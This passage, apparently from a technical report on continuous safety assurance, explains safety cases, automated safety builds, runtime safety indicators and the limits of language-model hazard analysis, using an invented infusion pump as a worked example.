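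Occasional reviews of the whole system can limit how many errors build up. If the team reassessed everything after every ten changes and found every earlier mistake, the chance of an undiscovered error would never rise above 18%. A real review would miss some mistakes, but it could catch problems caused by combinations of changes, which no analysis of a single change would reveal. The review team recommended mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft design, including the crew's role in flying it, at several points during certification.

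## How continuous safety work operates, step by step

Continuous safety work begins at the concept stage, when engineers write a hazard analysis and an outline safety argument. They keep the safety documents next to the code, in a form that software can read. The team has to check each change as it arrives, even if it also reviews the whole system after every ten changes. A program works out which safety claims the change might affect and stops the build if a claim has lost its evidence. People then decide how to repair the claim. After release, the developer measures how the product behaves and revises the analysis when the measurements contradict it.

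### The first analysis and an unfinished argument

People still do the first hazard analysis by hand. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021) outlines a highly automated version of the cycle, but it starts only after people have found the hazards, judged the risks and derived the safety requirements. Zeller, who works at Siemens, suggests that simulation could eventually take over part of this work if it covered the product's surroundings as well as the product. For the invented infusion pump, the simulation would have to include the tubing, the nurse and the pole, because without the pole it would not show gravity speeding up the flow.

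The team can outline the safety argument at the same time. Loba and colleagues recommend starting from a general pattern drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), then filling in its blanks, deleting what does not apply and adding what is missing. Their example is a fleet of automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs and are not designed for heavy snow. The pattern includes a claim that the vehicle recognises when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and the engineers fill in snowfall and road type as conditions to monitor. They also find that the pattern has no claim about what the truck does next, so they add a claim that it manoeuvres into a low-risk state. Loba and colleagues would then correct the pattern so that the next project does not start with the same omission.

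An outline for the pump could claim that a stuck valve gives the patient no more than a certain volume of unwanted drug, and leave the volume blank. To fill in the blank, somebody has to ask a clinician how much extra drug a patient can tolerate. At this stage, the answer can still influence the choice of valve.

### Safety records that software can read

Many companies would put this outline in a text document. Zeller argues that automation is hardly possible with text and images, because they do not link pieces of information closely enough. Language models have become much better at reading such documents since he wrote this, but a developer would still need to check what the models extract.

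The pump's makers could instead store each requirement as a record with an identifier, a value, a unit, an owner and links to other records. The evidence for the 2 ml claim then includes a formula:

volume after a stuck valve = maximum flow × (detection time + shut-off time) ÷ 3,600

Suppose tests show that the shut-off mechanism takes 1.2 seconds to act. With the flow in millilitres an hour and the times in seconds, the software calculates 500 × (10 + 1.2) ÷ 3,600, or about 1.6 ml, and compares the result with the 2 ml limit. The hazard table, the test script and the report for the FDA all take the detection time from a single record, so if a programmer lengthens it from 10 seconds to 12, the old figure no longer remains in another department's spreadsheet.

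Because the records are linked, a program can do the first part of a change impact analysis in seconds. This is the tracing that an engineer does in Kelly and McDermid's method. Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, suggest showing the results in the programmer's code editor. A programmer about to change the flow sensor's software would see a list of the hazards that the change might affect and could update the analysis before submitting the code.

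### What a safety build checks

An ordinary build assembles the program and runs its tests. A safety build also checks automatically that the safety documents and evidence still agree with the system. Vöst, of BMW, and Stefan Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, were early proponents of what they called "continuous safety builds". (Michael Wagner, who co-wrote the *Safety Factories* manifesto, is a different person.) They wanted developers to update the safety analysis alongside the code, store both under version control, generate tests from the analysis and run those tests with every build. If a safety test failed, the software would not go to customers. They presented the approach as a hypothesis, and the unsolved problems they listed included how to generate new tests fully automatically when a safety requirement changes.

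Zeller covered more of the safety life cycle. In his pipeline, each component has its own small fault tree, and software uses the design to combine these into a fault tree for the whole system. If the pump's makers replace the valve, they replace its fault tree and the software recalculates the rest. The pipeline also uses the fault trees to choose which faults to cause deliberately during testing. For example, a test might send the pump's software a signal that the valve has closed when it is still open. The test results become evidence in the safety case.

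Loba and colleagues say readers could take Zeller's diagram to support the historical view, because it places the safety argument near the end, just before certification. This criticism is fair for the first release, but it matters less once the pipeline runs every few weeks, because each round then ends shortly before the next begins.

In their 2025 manifesto, Cârlan and colleagues make a closed safety case a condition of a successful build. A safety case is closed when every claim in it has enough evidence. This requirement fills a gap in the 2016 proposal, under which a product could pass all its safety tests even though the argument connecting those tests to the safety claims was out of date. The table paraphrases their nine principles and applies them to the pump.

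| Principle | What the developer does | Invented pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety documents as code | Writes hazard analyses and safety cases in a form software can process, and stores them with the code and tests | The 2 ml claim has a formula that the build can calculate |
| 2. Single source of truth | Stores each fact once and generates every other view of it | The test script and the FDA report both read the same detection time |
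| 3. Automated impact analysis | Records dependencies precisely enough for software to find what a change may affect | A new maximum flow flags the volume limit and its tests |
| 4. Safety builds | Checks with each system build that the safety documents match the system and that it meets its safety goals | The build stops if the calculated volume exceeds 2 ml |
| 5. The safety case drives the build | Uses the safety case to decide which analyses and tests to run | The build requests a new stuck-valve test because the 2 ml claim depends on it |
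| 6. Eventual consistency | Tolerates a gap for a time, provided that everyone can see it | The safety case shows that the new valve has no test result yet |
| 7. Live documentation | Generates reports from current records and lets people query them | A reviewer asks which tests support the 2 ml claim |
| 8. Company-wide safety mindset | Makes sure that all staff know the safety goals and how their work contributes | The sensor's programmer knows why detection time matters |
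| 9. Accountability | Records who requested, made and checked each change | The history names the person who approved a new detection time |

Software can enforce all nine principles except the eighth. A company could follow the others and still treat a passing build as one more box to tick.

The third principle involves a compromise. If the links are too coarse, every change flags much of the safety case, and engineers learn to dismiss the warnings. Incomplete links are more dangerous because the software misses claims that the change affects, and engineers get no warning about them. Suppose a change affects 12 records and the software has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. It then has only about a 54% chance (0.95^12) of finding all 12. The 95% is illustrative, since Cârlan and colleagues give no measured error rates for automated impact analysis.

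### Gaps that everyone can see

A stricter rule than the sixth principle would make early safety work almost impossible. A team that has just chosen a valve, for example, has no test results for it. If every missing result stopped all work, the team would have a strong reason to leave its claim about the valve out of the safety case until the tests were finished, which would bring back the historical view.

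Under the manifesto, the build detects the gap and adds it to a list of temporary exceptions. Development continues, but the safety case does not count as passing. *Safety Factories Manifesto*, a shorter version on the project's website, says developers may allow inconsistencies temporarily but must make them explicit. Cârlan and colleagues add that it is difficult to decide which checks should stop a build, and suggest that independent assessors could help.

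Making gaps visible is not enough. The Nimrod's hazard log had many entries marked "Open", and the people responsible still signed off the safety case. The manifesto sets no limit on how long a gap may last. A developer could set one by giving each exception an owner and an expiry date, after which the build would fail. The developer could also refuse to release a product with any exception that affects a serious hazard. Engineers could keep extending the date, but each extension would leave a record with someone's name on it.

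The tolerance also has to end at release. Loba and colleagues say a safety argument should never be invalid while the product is in use. A missing test result is unfinished work during development, but after release patients bear the risk that the test would have failed.

### A faster pump

Suppose hospitals want the example pump to deliver fluids faster in emergencies, so its makers raise the maximum rate from 500 ml an hour to 1,000. An engineer changes one number in the record for requirement R1 and starts a build.

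At the new rate, about 0.278 ml flows each second, so a fault that goes undetected for 10 seconds delivers about 2.8 ml before the shut-off mechanism starts to move. The mechanism takes another 1.2 seconds, which brings the total the software calculates to 3.1 ml. This exceeds the claimed maximum of 2 ml, so the claim fails and the build stops.

The patient receives 2 ml after 7.2 seconds, so detection must take less than that. Subtracting 1.2 seconds for the shut-off leaves 6 seconds, with no margin at all. The software can do this arithmetic but cannot choose how to solve the problem. The makers have at least three options:

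- They could detect the fault sooner. The software would have less time to distinguish a stuck valve from a noisy sensor reading, so it might raise more false alarms. A false alarm that stops a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure is a hazard too.
- They could allow the higher rate only for plain fluids. An extra 3 ml of salt water will harm few adults, but 3 ml of a concentrated opioid might kill one. The pump would then need a reliable way to know what is in the bag.
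- They could raise the limit from 2 ml to 3.5 ml. This takes a few seconds and makes the calculation pass, so it is the change that most needs an independent check. Only clinical evidence that patients can tolerate the larger dose would justify it.

Suppose a safety engineer and a clinician agree on a detection time of 5 seconds. The expected volume is then 1,000 × 6.2 ÷ 3,600, or about 1.7 ml. The table shows what happens to the records.

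| Record | Before | After | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, maximum flow | 500 ml an hour | 1,000 ml an hour | An engineer, at the hospitals' request |
| R2, detection time | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | The safety engineer and the clinician |
| R3, volume limit | 2 ml | 2 ml | The clinician confirms that it still suits the patients |
| Calculated volume | 1.6 ml | 3.1 ml, then 1.7 ml | The software recalculates it after each change |
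| Tests T1 to T3 | Passed | No valid result until testers repeat them | The software withdraws the old results |
| Chance that the monitor misses a stuck valve | One in 1,000 | Unknown | Engineers measure it again, because the monitor has less time |
| Hazard of an interrupted drug supply | Accepted with a 10-second monitor | Open | The safety engineer reviews it |

The old test results were correct, but only for an earlier version of the pump. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety arguments, says the link between evidence and a claim may be flawed if the evidence is about a previous version of the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for evidence with timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. With such links, the build can detect that test T3 was run on software with a 10-second monitor and reject the result, even though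 it is still marked "passed" in the file.

Someone who doesn't understand the pump could easily miss the last two rows. The 2 ml formula leaves out the monitor's reliability and the danger of a false alarm, so a build that checked only this formula would pass as soon as somebody entered a detection time of 5 seconds. If the records linked the detection time to both risks, the software could flag them, but a person would still have to judge how many false alarms are acceptable.

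This human work can take much longer than the build. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight practitioners in the car industry for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*. The paper reports that even a slight change to the speed range of an automated driving function requires a new or revised hazard analysis, which takes several weeks to months in practice. A higher speed might also require longer-range sensors than a car already on the road has. The pump's makers could have the same problem if the existing flow sensor is too slow for a 5-second monitor.

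### An argument that updates itself

Software can also rewrite parts of the safety argument. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues demonstrated this on a model of an inspection robot for a nuclear storage facility in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). They used formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a model of a system meets its specification. Their type of formal verification examines every state the model can reach, whereas a test tries only some of the situations a system might face.

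The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures radiation at each. If the radiation passes one threshold, the robot slows down. If it passes a higher threshold, the robot stops and waits for retrieval. In both cases, it ignores steering commands from its operator, who might otherwise override the safety response.

Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the model with two sets of tools. They used one to examine the logic of the robot's safety controller, and found that the controller could never get stuck in a state with no possible next step. They used the other, a program called PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot would enter a forbidden zone or run low on battery. They wrote 17 properties for PRISM to check.

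They then built a plug-in that starts whenever an engineer saves a file of these properties. It runs PRISM, reads the results and generates a new argument in GSN. The top claim is that the model satisfies the properties, and each property has its own claim below that, with PRISM's result as the evidence. An engineer who changes a requirement therefore doesn't have to copy the new results into the safety case by hand.

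This automated one step in the cycle. Engineers still had to connect the logic checker's results by hand and insert the notes specifying what a monitoring system should watch. The framework also covers how the argument would change during operation and after updates, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have not yet built those parts. The trigger they describe responds to a saved property file, so an engineer who changed only the robot's model would apparently have to save the properties again to refresh the argument.

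The top claim is also weaker than a claim that the robot is safe. PRISM can prove that the robot in the model slows down after a high radiation reading, but it cannot show that the radiation sensor works or that the engineers wrote down every property that matters.

### What a passing build cannot show

Every safety build has the same limit. A passing build shows that the records agree with one another and with the tests, which is useful, but the records can still be wrong.

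Suppose the pump's makers reached the rate of 1,000 ml an hour by fitting a wider valve. If that valve sticks open while the pump is on a tall pole, gravity drives 1,500 ml an hour through it. Nobody recorded that the valve's width affects the flow when it sticks open, so the software still uses 1,000 ml an hour. It calculates 1.7 ml and the build passes, although a patient would receive about 2.6 ml. Test T3 also passes if the testers keep the pump at the patient's level.

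The tools can also be wrong. If nobody reviews a tool's results, Zeller considers it mandatory to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. Suppose the program that assembles the fault trees mistakes an OR gate for an AND gate. It will make the same mistake in every build, and a long record of passing builds will make the result look more trustworthy. An engineer could check for such errors quickly by recalculating a few results by hand.

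Safety also depends on things outside the software. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that developers can verify safety only at the level of the whole system, including its hardware and mechanical parts. A server can run thousands of software tests overnight, but someone has to jam a real valve to find out how it sticks. The makers could connect a few pumps on a test bench to the build, which would cover the electronics and the shut-off mechanism. They would still have to observe nurses at work to learn whether anyone responds to the alarm at night.

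Vöst and Wagner foresaw that managers and developers might rely too much on safety builds and give up the full analysis. Programmers might also guess at the safety effects of their changes without enough training to judge them. Vöst and Wagner therefore kept a dedicated safety engineer to look at the whole system, and said that builds cannot replace regular full re-evaluations. Such a re-evaluation could find a mistake like the pump's missing link, because an engineer would start from the ways a patient could be hurt rather than from the existing records.

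### Measuring claims in operation

When the makers release the faster pump, they should keep an unchanged copy of that version's code, tests and safety case. If a hospital reports a problem two years later, engineers can see what they claimed about the version that hospital uses, even if newer versions have a different safety argument.

Engineers also need to know whether the claims in the safety case hold in use. They check this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced the concept for automated vehicles. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim, so engineers know which part of the argument to re-examine when a measurement crosses the threshold.

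*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard's distinction between lagging indicators, which count bad outcomes such as accidents, and leading indicators, which give earlier signs of trouble. The invented pump shows why the early signs matter. Its fault tree assumes that the valve sticks once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor misses one stuck valve in 1,000. Suppose hospitals use 1,000 pumps for 500 hours each a month, or 500,000 pump-hours. The makers expect about 50 stuck valves a month, and they set a threshold of 75, which the count would rarely exceed by chance.

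Hospitals with a tenth of the pumps then switch to a cleaning fluid that makes the valve stick once in 1,000 hours. Those pumps now produce about 50 stuck valves a month and the others about 45. The total of 95 is well above the threshold, so the makers will probably notice within a month. If they counted only overdoses, they would expect one about every 10 months instead of one every 20, and it could take years to tell that increase from chance.

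### How field data change confidence in a claim

According to *CUBICS* (2026), a study of safety-related machine learning, most systems that monitor a product in operation report only whether it has violated a constraint. They do not calculate how confident anyone should be in the safety claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues try to calculate that confidence for a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones around roadworks.

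They use subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps disbelief separate from ignorance. An opinion about a claim consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which always add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

b = r ÷ (r + s + W), d = s ÷ (r + s + W), u = W ÷ (r + s + W).

W is a constant, usually 2, that represents the uncertainty before there is any evidence. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates, whether the evidence is good or bad.

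In tests before deployment, the component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. The total, including W, is 2,442, so belief is 2,334 ÷ 2,442 = 0.9558, disbelief is 0.0434 and uncertainty is 0.0008. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then add some uncertainty because the test images may not represent real roads well, but the calculations below leave this out.

The indicator looks at ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The updated opinion is

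ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI),

where ω is the old opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the ten frames. The symbol ⊕ combines the two opinions, which here has the same effect as adding their counts together. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so that evidence of violations can count against the claim. The operation ⊠ applies a penalty by moving some of the belief in the claim to disbelief. It comes from an earlier paper, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*.

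If all ten frames are free of violations, there is no penalty. Belief becomes 2,344 ÷ 2,452, or 0.9560, which is barely higher than before. If two of the ten are violations, counting alone would reduce belief only to 0.9551, because ten frames weigh so little against more than 2,000 test results. The penalty is there to produce a faster response. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe it as proportional to the belief that a violation occurred, which is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.167. If the penalty moved exactly that share of the belief, the results would be:

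| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| After ten frames with two violations, by counting alone | 0.9551 | 0.0440 | 0.0008 |
| The same ten frames with the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.0008 |

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. When the component missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, belief in the claim fell quickly and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. A short night drive left more uncertainty because it produced too little evidence.

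The method deliberately departs from standard Bayesian updating because its designers wanted a prompt warning more than an exact estimate. The number 0.796 therefore works better as an alarm that takes past evidence into account, and should not be read as a 79.6% chance that the claim is true.

The alarm is reliable only if the indicator measures the right thing, and an indicator that looks reasonable may not. This one counts a frame as a success even if the component misses four cones out of ten, although tests before deployment found that it missed only about 4% of cones. The component could therefore become much worse while confidence in it kept rising. A frame with no cones in range also counts as a success, so driving along an empty road would strengthen the claim that the car can detect cones. Neither problem is hard to fix.

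The method has two deeper problems. First, the simulator has the position of every cone, but a car on a real road cannot count the cones it failed to detect without another source of information, such as a second type of sensor or a person who reviews recordings. Second, the method assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the others. Consecutive groups often show the same cones in the same light, so a hundred of them may contain little more information than one. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to address the second problem in future work.

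A similar calculation could cover the whole safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to each goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and calculates how confidence passes up the argument. If a claim depends on ten independent claims all being true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Developers who are fairly sure of each part can therefore overestimate how likely the overall claim is to be true.

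But the result depends on how engineers divide the argument and on the opinions they start with. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about safety arguments, warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. A pump maker that needed 95% confidence for a release could make a few starting opinions more confident until the overall figure reached 95%. Such numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to release a product.

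### What happens after a violation

Loba and colleagues want engineers to look for the root cause whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. Sometimes the product is working well and the threshold was a poor guess, so they correct the threshold. In other cases they have to change the product and the argument. If the automated trucks too often fail to recognise heavy snow, the operator could restrict where they drive or fit different sensors, and either change would need a revised safety case.

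Correcting the threshold takes much less work, so it is tempting. The pump's makers could raise their limit from 75 stuck valves a month to 100, and the warning would disappear. They should have to give a reason for the change that would convince someone outside the team, just as they would for raising the 2 ml limit.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues note that a developer can also react too readily. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations, and recording each decision. This rule suits retraining a cone detector, where an unnecessary change could introduce new faults, but it would be a poor way to handle a single violation that could kill someone.

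For the pump, the investigation leads to the cleaning fluid. The makers add it to the hazard analysis as a cause of a stuck valve, and the software recalculates the fault tree. The estimated overdose rate across all the pumps doubles to about one in five million hours. For the hospitals that use the fluid, it rises tenfold to one in a million hours. Because the average greatly understates the risk at those hospitals, an engineer has to decide whether they need their own claim in the safety case.

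The makers can tell hospitals to stop using the fluid at once, but this works only if every cleaner follows the instruction. A valve seal that resists the fluid would be a better control, but it would be a design change, so the makers would have to assess it like any other and repeat the stuck-valve tests before sending it to hospitals.

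## Whether continuous safety work is effective and affordable

It costs money to update the invented pump's safety analysis with every change and check it against measurements from hospitals. Counting the patients this work protects would be the most direct way to find out whether it is worth the cost, but serious accidents are too rare for that.

At the rate in the pump's original fault tree, 1,000 pumps would produce one overdose about every 20 months. Suppose continuous safety work halves this rate, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to wait until the pumps developed the old way had caused about 46 overdoses and the others about 23. With 1,000 pumps in each group, that would take about 77 years.

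Researchers therefore measure things that happen sooner than accidents, such as how many hazards a team finds, or they ask engineers what they think of a method. Many papers only propose a method. Others try one out, which can show whether people can use it and how much it costs. None of the studies below compares accident rates.

### The missing evidence on safety cases

The older methods have the same gap. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. All three work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The main review they found relied on published papers and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They dismiss reports of successful large projects as little more than anecdotes. Companies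 rarely publish their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

Nobody has measured the benefits of having a safety case, so nobody can cite measured benefits of keeping one up to date. This weakens the argument for continuous safety work, but it doesn't support writing the safety case only once. A developer who does that has no measured benefits to cite either, and must also explain why a document about an earlier version of the product should protect customers who use the current one.

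Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too. They prefer to ask whether safety cases achieve more than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. The same question applies to continuous safety work. A developer doesn't need a trial to know that an assessment of the current product is worth more than an assessment of an earlier version, but how much to spend on keeping the assessment current is much less clear.

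### What studies of agile safety work have measured

Most of the relevant studies concern agile development, in which software teams work in short cycles and adjust their plans after each one. An agile team that adds hazard analysis to every cycle is doing much of what continuous safety work requires, though an agile team can also ignore safety completely.

For *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018) searched for papers published between 2001 and 2017 and kept 34 of the 1,986 results. The table shows the benefits and difficulties that came up most often.

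| Benefit | Papers | Difficulty | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and others are more involved | 5 | Safety work needs extensive documents | 9 |
| Lower costs | 5 | It is unclear how much to plan in advance | 9 |
| Better quality | 4 | Standards encourage a one-way process | 6 |
| Stronger safety culture | 3 | Managers and others distrust agile methods | 5 |

These figures count the papers that raised each point. The five papers on lower costs may not all have measured a saving, because Kasauli and colleagues included potential benefits as well as observed ones. They also noticed that papers up to 2010 were very positive, while later ones discussed more and more difficulties.

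They also held a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies. Participants worried that certifying development tools would slow the tools' evolution, and that they had too many layers of requirements to keep the safety requirements current. Both problems would affect a company that wanted to introduce safety builds.

*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) reports a more detailed trial from the University of Stuttgart. It followed 14 students for a year as they developed a smart home with a smoke alarm, an automated parking system and a coffee machine. The students used Scrum, a popular agile method, in three-week cycles and did no safety analysis in the first five. In the sixth, the team's safety expert used STPA and found six software hazards, from which the team derived 15 safety requirements.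 The seventh cycle produced 10 more hazards and 24 more requirements. The students accepted all but one of the requirements in each of these two cycles and mitigated nine of the 16 hazards.

Even with a new analysis every three weeks, the safety requirements often came too late. The team agreed on them in the meeting that opened each cycle, and sometimes had to start designing and testing features without them. The safety expert also worked in a different room and at different hours from the developers. In response, Wang and colleagues put a second safety expert inside the team, added a weekly safety meeting and started safety planning before each cycle began.

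Wang and colleagues conclude that these changes improved safety, but their data only weakly support this. The team produced more safety requirements in the seventh cycle, before the changes, than in the tenth, after them, but it completed the analysis twice in the seventh cycle and only once in the tenth. Each cycle also covered different work, and a higher hazard count can mean a better analysis or a more dangerous product. Nobody recorded hazards during the first five cycles, so the study provides no comparison between the method and ordinary Scrum.

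The revised process in the study used two safety experts for 13 developers. A company with one safety engineer and four products could not come close to that level of staffing.

The Stuttgart method builds on SafeScrum, a version of Scrum that its Norwegian designers adapted to meet IEC 61508. The support for SafeScrum in these studies is mostly indirect, although it is often cited as a success. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier validation as theoretical. Kasauli and colleagues included a 2016 quality assurance paper by the designers and drew on it for recommended practices such as short cycles and daily meetings.

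*The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) recommends SafeScrum because it puts someone with safety knowledge inside the development team while leaving the final assessor outside. The review covers automated driving and the rapid release of software that learns from data collected on the road. It sorts the problems reported in the literature into 11 groups and matches them with proposed solutions. One proposal is to connect the failure rates in an FMEA directly to data from vehicles in use, so that the rates update automatically. The review is a good guide to what researchers have proposed, but even solutions that appear in several papers may be untested.

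Companies may be further behind than this literature implies. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 professionals about a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, then asked another six to evaluate their recommendations. Some individuals knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal arrangements for following it, and problems arose at every stage of the software pipeline. Two-thirds of the 12 interviewees worked in Sweden, and many participants had no practical experience of the subject. Their answers are therefore better evidence of the obstacles companies face than of what happens when a company overcomes them.

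The thesis also describes a method from Volvo Cars that combines automatic checks with workshops on the software's architecture. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld take it to show that safety analysis can fit into short development cycles, although the method depends on a particular modelling tool and still needs manual work. The Volvo method and the Stuttgart trial make continuous safety work look feasible, but neither shows whether the benefits justify the cost.

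### Whether language models make repeated analysis cheap

If continuous safety work made a good device too expensive to sell, some patients would be worse off, as well as the company. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by German industry groups in which 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for discontinuing medical products in the EU.

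Language models could reduce this cost, since much of hazard analysis is reading and writing text. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of people the app might affect and 145 losses those people might suffer. The model then listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars and, with human supervision, merged them into 50.

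The low price covers only the first draft. An engineer who spent two minutes on each of the 1,159 entries would need about 39 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost nearly 2,000 times as much as the model. Merging the list first saves most of that time, but someone still has to check that no rare hazard was lost when it was merged into a more general one. Hong and colleagues explored controls for only three of the 50 hazards.

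They also defined losses very broadly. One of their hazards is that the app does not personalise its recommendations, which would hardly count as a hazard for an infusion pump. A more serious one is that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. The example shows that a model can produce useful ideas quickly, but it cannot show how many important hazards the model missed, because there was no expert analysis for comparison.

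Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that many relied on small or public examples. Most also gave the model a fixed description of a system. Continuous safety work requires the model to revise an existing analysis after a design change without deleting a hazard that still matters, and a fixed description doesn't test that. The reviewers' own framework for medical devices would support such revisions, but they have not tested it yet.

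*SAFARI*, a benchmark that Wu, Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses much better data. It draws on 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers wrote for real car projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or drives forward when it should not. Nine language models had to describe what could happen in each situation and then rate the risk under ISO 26262.

The standard combines judgements of how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how demanding the safety requirements are. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. They also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as assigning the highest severity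 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

| Judgement | Best language model | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| How easily people can avoid harm | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Resulting ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The best models beat the rules, but not by enough to trust their ratings. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. When they explained first, they rated 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety requirements as needing only ordinary quality management, compared with 14.9% when they didn't. These errors are dangerous because engineers who followed such a rating would do too little safety work.

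Wu and colleagues say the models were better at describing hazards than at rating them, but this is true of only some parts of the description. The models almost always identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.200 out of 1 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to an accident. These low scores may be partly unfair, because in one example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road but the scenario printed beside it does not mention a slope. The benchmark also covers only one malfunction, and newer models may do better.

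These results suggest a limited saving of time. In the earlier example, a pump team with poor records had to repeat a 120-hour analysis after each of 12 changes, which added 1,440 hours over the year. If a model wrote each new draft and an engineer could check it in 20 hours, the extra work would fall to 240 hours. Starting early would then save as much time as it takes if late corrections took five times as long as early ones, rather than 25 times. But if the engineer has to redo every risk rating, most of the saving disappears.

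### How a draft can narrow the search

A fast AI draft could also make the engineer's own analysis worse. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. The draft determines which kinds of hazard the engineer thinks about. Checking the hazards it lists leaves less time to look for others. An engineer who does find something new may doubt it because the AI did not mention it. Managers who have seen the AI finish in minutes may shorten the schedule.

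Suppose a model gives the pump's safety engineer a list of 60 sensible hazards, including stuck valves, flat batteries and mistyped doses, but the list leaves out the height of the pole. She spends the week correcting the entries. The final document looks more thorough than the one she would have written alone, but it still lacks the hazard that made the 2 ml claim false.

Siddique estimates the size of this effect by assuming that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. The four effects, multiplied together, leave an engineer who reviews the AI's draft with only about 10% of her normal ability to find what it missed. Her chance of finding a missed issue is then 0.85 × 0.10, or about 0.086, so together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or about 68%, of the issues. The table gives Siddique's results for other arrangements.

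| Way of working | Issues found |
|---|---|
| One engineer works alone | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI helps with formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

Siddique makes clear that the inputs are assumptions, so these percentages are not measurements. The comparison also assigns three engineers to one arrangement and only one to most of the others. With three reviewers, the draft-first arrangement would find about 73% under the same assumptions and would still come last, but by a smaller margin.

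By the same formula, if the AI finds 65% of the issues, reviewing its draft is better than working alone only when the engineer keeps more than about two-thirds of her normal ability to notice what is missing. Nobody has measured how much of that ability safety engineers keep. The best evidence Siddique cites is an experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That is enough reason to have the engineer write her own list before reading the AI's draft. Writing the list adds little work when she would have to study the system anyway.

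Another approach is to check the analysis tool itself. For *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to perform STPA, then applied STPA to tools of this kind. The hazards they found included a tool keeping no record of which model had produced an analysis, and someone emailing a report that still contained errors. They turned the results into 29 rules, and their tool will not export a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer writes down a reason.

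They tested the 21 rules that govern the content of an analysis on 20 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. They also report that one of their earlier results disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. The higher score is encouraging, but it measures how well the tool behaves, not whether the tool finds more of the hazards in a real product.

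The design also has a gap, because the model draws the control structure that the tool works from. The tool creates an empty entry for each way a command in that structure could be unsafe, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. But if the model leaves out the nurse who hangs the pump, the tool creates no entries for the nurse, and Tetteh and colleagues' automatic checks could all still pass.

### Clutter and automated boxes

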